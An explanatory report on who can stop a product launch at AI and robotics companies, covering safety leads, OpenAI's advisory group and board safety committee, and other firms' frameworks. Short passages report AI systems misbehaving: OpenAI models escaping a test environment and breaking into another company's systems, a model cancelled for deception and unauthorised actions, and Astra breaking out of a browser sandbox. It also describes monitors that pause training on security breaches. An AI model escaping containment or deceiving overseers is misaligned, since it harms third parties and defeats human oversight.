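# Who can stop a launch: the release authority of safety leads in AI and robotics companies

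## What does it mean to have the power to stop a launch?

Release authority is the recognised power to decide whether a company may release a product. Companies that make AI models, robots and driverless cars usually divide the work behind this decision among several people. Engineers build the product, a safety function judges whether it is safe enough, and someone more senior, often the chief executive, makes the go/no-go decision, the final choice to release the product or hold it back. The safety lead is the person who heads the safety function, whatever their job title. No useful product is free of risk, so a "go" also means that somebody accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

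Suppose a start-up selling a household robot has just hired a head of product safety. The launch is on Friday. In three of this week's 200 test trials, the robot's arm failed to stop when a person stepped into its path. The head of product wants to ship now and send out a software fix next month, but the safety lead expects an injury before then. What can the safety lead do?

A job description may not show whether a safety lead can stop a launch. 1X's *Head of Robot Safety & Compliance*, an advertisement from a Californian maker of humanoid home robots, lists eight duties, including risk assessment, certification and tests of worst-case failures, but not the power to hold a release. The duties in OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, for a comparable post at the maker of ChatGPT, include making sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", which could describe either an adviser or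 someone who can block a launch. Either company may settle the matter in its internal rules, and a new safety lead would do well to read them before a dispute arises. Disputes can end up in court, as one did between the robot maker Figure AI and its former head of product safety.

### Four forms of release authority

The table lists forms of the power to stop a launch from weakest to strongest, based on how hard it is to overrule an objection. An override is a decision by someone more senior to release despite an objection.

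| Form | If the safety lead does nothing | Who can overrule | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory review | The launch goes ahead | The decision-maker, who may reject the advice | A report or an email, perhaps only a remark in a meeting |
| Right to escalate | The launch goes ahead | The senior person who hears the objection | A dated objection and, if the rules require one, a reply |
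| Required signature | The launch stops | Anyone whom the rules allow to sign instead | A signed form, or a blank line |
| Veto | The launch goes ahead, unless the rules also require a signature | Only someone above the safety lead | A written refusal and, after an override, the name of the person who gave it |

If safety review is only advisory, the head of product can read the safety lead's memo on Wednesday and the company can still ship the robot on Friday without anyone breaking a rule. The memo still has some force, because the head of product now knows about the three failures and will have to explain the launch if the robot's arm hits a child.

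A right to escalate lets the safety lead take an objection past the head of product to someone with less at stake in the launch date. If the launch must wait for an answer, the safety lead in effect holds a temporary veto. If it doesn't, the chief executive may not consider the objection until after the launch. VDA's *Product Compliance Volume 2* (2025), non-binding guidance from the German car industry's association, gives the example of a medium-sized company where a committee decides what to do about products that break a safety or legal requirement. Its members come from nine functions, including product safety, production, sales and legal. They must decide unanimously, and any disagreement goes to corporate management. A single dissenting member from safety can therefore send a decision to management, but so can one from sales, which means the committee can't stop deliveries on its own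 unless every member agrees.

When a launch requires the safety lead's signature, it cannot go ahead while the lead is unconvinced, on holiday or still waiting for data. But "sign-off" often means something weaker. Bain & Company, the consultancy behind the RAPID scheme for assigning decision roles, gives a safety executive as an example of someone who must "agree" to a proposal, but says that such people have no veto. If the two sides cannot settle, their dissent goes to the decision-maker, who may take the risk anyway. *The RAPID Decision-Making Tool for Nonprofits* (Ciccarone, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) describes the holders of the same role as people who "must agree with the final recommendation", which sounds much firmer. Two managers reading these accounts could form opposite ideas of what the safety lead's signature does.

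A safety lead's power to stop a launch also depends on what their signature covers. Bain & Company describes a medical device company whose compliance group had to approve marketing brochures and ended up ruling on the colours, until the company limited it to checking the text against federal regulations. That limit was sensible for brochures, but if a robot safety lead's signature covers only certification, the arm's three failures could fall outside it.

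Unlike a required signature, a veto stops a launch only if the safety lead acts, so the launch goes ahead if the lead is slow or never hears of it. Once the lead has used the veto, however, the head of product cannot lift it. The VDA guidance contains a model letter of appointment that gives a plant's product safety representative the power to block products or stop production when a product breaks a requirement. Under the same letter, the representative reports to the site managers, whose output the block would halt, and the letter contains no rule on who may lift a block. A company that wanted launches blocked by default, and the decision protected from pressure, could require the safety lead's signature and let only the board sign in the lead's place.

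VDA recommends taking minutes at every committee meeting, filing them centrally, and documenting decisions so that a later reader can follow them. It also advises staff to keep to facts and leave out emotion and sarcasm, since the documents may come out in litigation. Executives will probably think longer about an override if their names are recorded with it.

### Formal and real authority

Written rules only partly determine who has the power to stop a launch. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argue that a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

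In their model a superior manages to inform herself about the options with probability E, at a cost g(E) in time and effort. The subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite option, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts the subordinate's favourite, from which she can expect αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the subordinate's choice serves her. Her expected payoff is

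E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

and the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − E)·e. Put a chief executive into the formula, with an adviser who has a 90% chance of understanding the test results. If the chief executive has only a 20% chance of understanding them herself, the adviser decides 72% of the time, with no formal power whatever. If she follows the testing closely and her chance rises to 80%, the adviser's share drops to 18%.

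The adviser in that calculation is whoever gives the chief executive the recommendation, which at the robot company is the head of product. Bain & Company estimates that the person who prepares a recommendation typically does 80% of the work in a decision, and that if they do it well, the recommendation is usually accepted. A safety lead who only comments on someone else's launch plan is therefore at a disadvantage.

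Time pressure makes the problem worse. In another version of the model, Aghion and Tirole let the superior choose how long to investigate while delay reduces her profits. They found that the more urgent the decision, the more likely she is to approve the proposal after a cursory look. They give the example of outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they become involved only once it is finished. A safety lead who first sees the test results on Wednesday is in much the same position, even with a veto.

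Formal power can also reduce the information its holder receives. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate volunteers less to a superior who can overrule him when their aims differ sharply. The model is about bosses, so applying it to safety leads is a guess, but an engineer might plausibly mention an odd test result to an adviser and not to someone who can cancel Friday's launch.

Economists disagree about whether a subordinate can hold formal authority. Aghion and Tirole thought that a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can give a subordinate decision rights that a superior cannot take back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Baker and colleagues seem right about a veto that rests on an internal policy, because the chief executive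 can rewrite the policy. Ciccarone and colleagues similarly observe from practice that a leader who keeps a veto "in their pocket" has not given the decision away.

The boss's wish to be known for keeping her word protects the safety lead in such a company. Aghion and Tirole expected this wish to restrain a boss mainly in matters of little importance to her, but a launch date is usually important to her.

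### Where the safety lead sits

The reporting line determines who hears an objection first, and usually who sets the safety lead's pay and budget. Safety leads often sit within engineering. 1X, for example, lists its head of robot safety under Hardware Engineering. This keeps the safety lead close to the test data, which is a source of real authority, but their boss may have promised to deliver the robot soon. Safety staff can also be responsible for speed themselves. 1X's *Staff/Senior Staff Safety Assurance Engineer* has to hold the robots to rigorous safety standards "while enabling rapid product iteration".

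The conflict is plainer when the safety lead reports to the head of product, who owns the launch, because the safety lead must go above their own boss for an objection to have any effect. Reporting to a legal or compliance department reduces the conflict, since that department has no launch date of its own. But its lawyers tend to ask whether a product breaks a rule, and a new kind of home robot can be dangerous without breaking one.

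A safety lead who reports directly to the chief executive doesn't have to go through layers of management, but must still compete for the attention of a busy executive who may have announced the launch date herself. A board can overrule the chief executive, and OpenAI has a board committee on safety as well as an internal advisory group. But directors meet infrequently and depend on managers for information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the in-house use of their own models, warns that even an external board may fail if others can disband or overrule it.

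General Motors combined two of these arrangements in 2014. Its new head of vehicle safety, Jeff Boyer, reported to the vice president for vehicle engineering but, according to Automotive Fleet, also had direct access to the company's leadership and board. Such access lets a safety lead bypass an obstructive boss, though the boss may hold it against them at their next appraisal.

Sometimes nobody holds the post. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that two reassignments and a departure left OpenAI's preparedness work without a dedicated permanent head at the end of 2025. Under the VDA guidance, responsibility for a vacant post returns to the person who delegated it until a successor takes over.

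### Release gates

A release gate is a point in development that a product cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. It moves the argument over a problem like the arm from two days before launch to a time when a fix is cheap and nobody has booked the launch event. The robot company might require 1,000 trials without a failed stop before any robot leaves the laboratory, and another 1,000 in volunteers' homes before general sale. The safety lead then need only point to a number that the head of product accepted in the spring.

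*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure behind such gates. The company compares the risk with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again, and it releases only once the risk is acceptable. AI companies apply this procedure unevenly. Some treat crossing a threshold as a tripwire that means "do not release", while others add safeguards and may then go ahead with the launch. A company can also decide never to release a model. OpenAI dropped its Astra 6.1 model after internal tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

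Some gates require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues see value in safety cases but warn that they can give false comfort, because they cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified.

Rules for stopping a launch also need to say who makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks for its go/no-go rules because the policy matched risks to actions clearly enough but left unclear who decides. The policy scored zero on whether it names a person responsible for each main risk.

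### What counts as a release, and what a company can undo

AI companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them to the public, so a safety lead with authority only over public launches can't stop that earlier use. Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to deploy systems internally than about how they decide to release them.

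How far a company can undo a release depends on the product. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and the company can never retrieve every copy. A company that hosts the model on servers it controls can limit access to a few customers at first and switch the model off if things go badly.

A home robot falls between the two. An update over the internet may fix a software fault, but a weak joint means a recall. A recall works only if the company can find the owners and get them to act. Brenner and Cohen discuss this problem with a former head of recall management at the American road-safety regulator in *Jennifer Timian Podcast Transcript*. For cars already with customers, VDA lists responses ranging from a repair at the next workshop visit or an over-the-air update to a full recall.

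A software update can spread the same mistake across a fleet of driverless cars within a day, unless the company sends it to a few cars first. The company can often restore the old version just as fast. Removing the human safety driver takes away the person who caught the car's errors, even if the product stays the same. The company can put the driver back the next day, but if its rules don't treat removing the driver as a release, the safety lead may have no say in the decision.

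All this affects how much a late objection is worth. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who may start a project without approval and a superior who can stop it afterwards at a cost c. The superior will stop it only if she gains more than c by doing so. Suppose the faulty arm threatens £3 million of harm and a month's delay costs £1 million. On Wednesday, the safety lead's evidence is enough to justify waiting. A week later, 2,000 robots are in people's homes and a recall costs £5 million, so the same evidence no longer justifies stopping, at least for a company that values injuries in money. If a model's weights have been published, the company can't retrieve the copies at any price, and an objection can influence only the next model. For a hosted model, c may be small, and a late objection keeps more of its value.

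There is therefore a case for lighter checks on releases that a company can undo. Bain & Company calls these "two-way door" decisions and advises against collecting too much input on them. OpenAI's "iterative deployment" follows a related idea, which is to release a system and then strengthen the safeguards as problems emerge. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports a departing safety employee's objection. The objection has some merit, because withdrawing a hosted model the day after it helped somebody plan a cyberattack won't stop the attack. Before agreeing that a launch is reversible, a safety lead has to ask how much damage the product could do in the hours or weeks before anyone notices the problem and withdraws it.

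## Who has the final say over releasing an AI model?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the nonprofit board that controls the company can stop the release. OpenAI's published rules don't require a safety lead's signature. Anthropic came closer to requiring one in 2025, when its rules had the chief executive and a safety officer decide jointly. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta left the decision to internal councils or senior executives.

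### How OpenAI reviews a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for releasing its most dangerous models. It covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has a High threshold, where a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, where it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

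These rules cover public launches, powerful AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and big changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from several departments, decides whether the rules apply. This is one of the few matters on which the SAG makes the final decision.

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that may be able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would meet the company's threshold for High capability. Before launch, staff decide which test scores would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold. They then run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get around a model's refusals. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety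 Advisory Group (SAG).

The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for further testing, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. It considers the scores but doesn't decide on them alone. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

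A model that the SAG rates High also needs a Safeguards Report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The report lists the ways the model could contribute to a biological attack, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. For example, OpenAI might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor for people who get round the refusals, and restrict some uses to customers whose identity it has checked.

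The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Under the framework, it should try to keep its demands as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible, which favours fixing a launch over cancelling it.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Safeguards that the SAG once considered too weak could therefore later be enough for the same model.

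### The chief executive's decision

Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards on the biology model inadequate. It sends an advisory recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk. They can reject the recommendation, and they don't have to wait for one, because the SAG cannot "filibuster".

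OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive makes the final judgement of what is sufficient, after the SAG has given its opinion. A chief executive who disagreed with the SAG could therefore release the model without admitting to any breach of the framework.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. If a member repeatedly objects to launches, leadership could decline to reappoint them rather than dismiss them. Whether this has ever happened is not public, but members presumably know that it could.

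The SAG still has some real authority. Its members will often understand the test results better than the chief executive does, and Aghion and Tirole argue that superiors tend to defer to subordinates who are better informed. OpenAI also promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. For major launches, the company publishes its reasons for deploying the model. Colleagues would therefore probably find out if a chief executive overrode the SAG.

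OpenAI's safety leads have a smaller role than their titles suggest. The head of preparedness, whose job advertisement mentions launch decisions, doesn't appear in Appendix B. The "safety organization leader" does, but only as the SAG's partner in overseeing the framework. It is also somewhat unclear who now does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

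The chief executive can also change the rules. The SAG reviews any proposed amendment to the framework, and its recommendation follows the same path as one about a model. Baker and colleagues saw this weakness in any authority that rests on a boss's own policy. A check that the chief executive can't remove has to come from the board.

### The board committee that can halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI turned into an independent oversight committee in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the SSC on the safety tests for major models, and the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would do so "along with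 the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could act alone.

Appendix B, written seven months later, seems to suggest the opposite. It lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports from leadership, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

The SSC's position became much stronger in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the launch. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings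 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching commitment.

The SAG could therefore recommend launching the biology model, the chief executive could approve it, and the SSC could still stop it. The committee holds a veto that nobody in the company's management could overrule. When SSC members and the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests.

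The SSC may have a stronger power than a veto. The California memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. This right amounts to a required signature if every major launch needs the committee's approval, but it is no more than a veto if the committee can only object. OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates from two AI policy groups, has asked it to disclose the wording.

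Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He added that its requests for more data before "final review" had held up other models. This suggests that launches wait for the committee in practice, although testimony about past practice is weaker evidence than a written rule.

The SSC's power is also harder to take away than the SAG's role. The memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The Foundation's board still controls the committee, and OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but does not have to get permission. However, if the board removed the SSC's power to halt releases, it would be breaking a commitment to the attorney general, who can sue.

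OpenAI named four members to the committee in 2024: Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed all four as Foundation directors in June 2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on making AI systems behave as intended until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. Christiano is unlikely to approve launches out of habit, since he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

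### Can the committee use its power?

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though the Foundation had hired people to give away money. Without staff, the committee can do little to check the company's account of its own tests.

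Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the SSC lacks staff, it is probably because the board hasn't insisted on them.

Getting information is also a problem for the SSC. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier containment failures. Kolter can attend OpenAI's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, but this helps only if managers tell the directors. The SSC may get better evidence from outsiders in future. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring under *Our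 first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026. Their findings would be most useful to the SSC if they reached it without passing through management.

Critics also object that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site's assessment from November 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, all except Kolter and Christiano. The nine include Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the Foundation is supposed to check. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the SSC, most of its members also sit on the board of the company whose launches they may have to stop.

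OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would, and on safety questions the rules require them to put the mission first in both roles. But a director who has spent months supporting a product's launch may find it hard to judge it afresh. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) similarly warned that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two sets of duties separate.

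The Foundation also has its own financial interest. It owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, and will receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could make the SSC favour speed. The rule against considering shareholders' interests should prevent that, at least formally. Still, a long delay could cost the Foundation money it intends to spend on curing diseases, and a director might see that spending as part of the mission.

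Another worry is how the Foundation's leaders see its role. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI doesn't think of the Foundation as an overseer. That may be too harsh, since Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers.

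Staff who want to raise a concern may also find it hard to tell who is responsible. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter about their dismissal from OpenAI to the SSC, the SAG and a "Mission Advisory Council". They described all three as responsible for overseeing safety, but neither of OpenAI's two frameworks mentions the council.

### New rules, and a model that outran the old ones

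The second of those frameworks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, and it sets a lower bar for serious harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet only the newer definition.

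Under the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The framework refers to Appendix B for who makes that judgement, so the chief executive still decides. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks, and the SSC sees material changes to the framework.

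Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The newer framework doesn't repeat the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, says less about the SAG, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released externally. OpenAI writes in the document that the two frameworks work together and that the older one continues to cover practices beyond what the law requires. On that reading, the older commitments still stand, but those missing from the newer framework may be harder to enforce, because OpenAI risks legal penalties for breaking the newer one.

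The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, it hadn't changed since April 2025. It still described the SSC's powers from before the agreements with the attorneys general. More seriously, it contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to write them before any model reached that level, and in the meantime the framework required it to halt further development.

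In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused some training, tightened security and promised to revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later, with an account of its risks in *Safety overview* (2026).

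OpenAI did slow down, and it described the new safeguards in some detail. But it had no published Critical standard to measure them against, so the company was in effect setting the standard and judging whether it had met it within the same few weeks. Outsiders also can't tell from the two September announcements who approved the release, what the SAG recommended, or whether the chief executive followed or overrode its advice.

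Some of the changes give staff more power to stop work before a launch. Models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own employees can use them. OpenAI has also expanded automatic monitoring of its training runs and tests. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This resembles a factory worker's stop-work authority, but it applies to training runs and tests, not to the decision to launch.

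### Emotional harm and other risks outside the rules

Most of the harm people associate with chatbots falls outside this process. Suppose tests show that a new model tends to encourage lonely teenagers to withdraw from their families. This would not fit any of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework, however many users it affected, so it wouldn't trigger the ban on release without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. The company studies its models' effects on emotional well-being separately.

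The newer framework adds "harmful manipulation", but this mainly covers election interference and other organised campaigns to influence the public. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be true for a propaganda campaign, which is visible only once somebody runs it, but a vulnerable user could be harmed before monitoring detects anything.

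OpenAI tests for everyday harms. It reported that, with users under 18, Astra kept to age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risk, OpenAI also lists unsafe and misleading outputs among the risks it assesses. It sorts risks into those it can accept, those it must reduce, and those so serious that they require redesign, escalation or avoidance. But neither of its frameworks names a person who must approve a launch when the concern is emotional harm. The decision presumably stays with the chief executive unless he has delegated it.

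The SSC could halt the release, since its power to do so applies even when a model is below every risk threshold. In the same memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep reducing risks to teenagers. It is less clear whether emotional harm counts as a "safety and security" matter, because OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. If the committee reads it broadly, it is the only body with a clear written power to stop a launch over the risk to lonely teenagers.

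### How other companies divide the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, gave the decision to release a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff sent them a capability report, and they then decided together whether the model was safely below the next danger threshold and whether to deploy it. The officer's listed duties included approving deployment decisions, which was close to requiring a safety lead's signature, so a refusal should have been enough to stop a launch. But the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, and had a large part in developing the models.

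Before a launch, the two had to share their decision and the report with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to choose a majority of the directors. This gave the board and the trust a chance to intervene, but the launch did not require their approval. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause, regardless of what competitors did, whenever its safeguards fell short. The new version put more weight on published risk reports and safety goals. Without a fixed commitment to cite, a safety officer will find it harder to argue for stopping a launch.

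Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, barred the general release of any model that reached one of the framework's danger thresholds until an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the model's safety case adequate. The rule blocked release even if the body made no decision, but its wording let Google choose which body decided.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gave the final decision on high-risk models to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, after a recommendation from staff. Meta's framework from the same month ruled out releasing models rated high-risk and required development to stop on those rated critical. Senior decision-makers led the review. Under both frameworks, executives accepted the risk, rather than a separate safety officer.

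| Company and date of rules | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule | Must a named safety officer sign? | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025–26) | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC can halt a release; board can reverse a decision | No | A launch can proceed without the SAG; whether it needs the SSC's approval depends on an unpublished contract |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Staff, through a capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers | Yes, as joint decision-maker | No launch until both have decided |
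| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff, through a safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named | No | No general release of a model at a danger threshold until the body accepts the safety case |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff, who make a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Nobody named | No | A high-risk model waits for approval |
| Meta (February 2025) | Staff and senior decision-makers | Senior decision-makers | Nobody named | No | A model rated high-risk stays unreleased |

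## What has happened when safety concerns met an AI launch date?

AI companies have held back some models on safety grounds and released others despite their own staff's doubts. OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its planned release in October 2026, while Google launched its Bard chatbot in 2023 after two of its reviewers tried to stop it. In most known cases, outsiders can find out what the concern was but not who made the final decision.

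| Product | Concern | Outcome | Who decided, as far as outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held or limited** | | | |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Nobody can recall published weights | About three weeks' delay | Sam Altman announced it |
| Unnamed OpenAI models, before May 2026 | Unknown | At least two delays | The SSC requested them |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Access for approved organisations only | Anthropic, no person named |
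| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattacks | "Several weeks" of delay, then release | OpenAI, no person named |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | Cancellation | OpenAI, no person named |
| **Went ahead** | | | |
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing, India, 2022 | No safety review | Test on real users | Microsoft |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | False and dangerous answers | Release as an "experiment" | Senior Google leaders |
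| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time for testing | Release on schedule | OpenAI's leaders |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt something was off | Release, then withdrawal within days | OpenAI, no person named |

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. Altman postponed the release twice. In June he hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing" connected with the model, which suggests the first delay had little to do with safety. In July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without setting a new date. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that he wanted time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they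 were out.

Altman's announcement did not mention an objection from anyone in particular. Aidan Clark, who led the project, praised the model's abilities but said OpenAI had a high bar for an open model and needed more time.

OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Before the release, its researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, since anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold. Altman had promised this kind of testing in July, so his reason for the delay is believable. But OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its model, because the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled a strong open model, Kimi K2, hours before he announced the delay.

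### The safety committee's requests for delay

The best evidence that a board committee has delayed AI launches comes from Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Kolter described the SSC's two formal requests and the delays caused by its questions, and said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Kolter testified in May 2026, before OpenAI slowed Astra down, so he was probably talking about other models.

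The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority. It could also mean that the committee asked only for delays that managers could tolerate or would have chosen anyway. A launch that Altman wanted and the committee refused would be a harder test, but OpenAI has not disclosed one.

A request for data can delay a launch without anyone calling the model unsafe. Part-time directors may find making such a request easier than ordering a halt, but it works only while managers are willing to wait for the answer. The delay also leaves less of a record than a halt would. If a model comes out in June instead of May because a director asked for more test results, an outsider is unlikely to find out.

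### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to approved organisations. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, mentions that OpenAI refused in 2019 to release one of its early GPT models, which it considered too dangerous. That model was GPT-2. OpenAI published smaller versions in stages and the full one nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

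A safety lead may find it easier to win a restricted release than a delay, because the head of product still gets a launch and some customers. The company also learns how the model behaves outside its own tests. But a restricted release protects the public only if the approved organisations keep their access secure, and the company will face the same argument again when it wants to release the model to everyone else.

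### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI partly held GPT-6 Astra back and partly launched it despite known concerns. The case for slowing down came from test results, and OpenAI has not named anyone who objected. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

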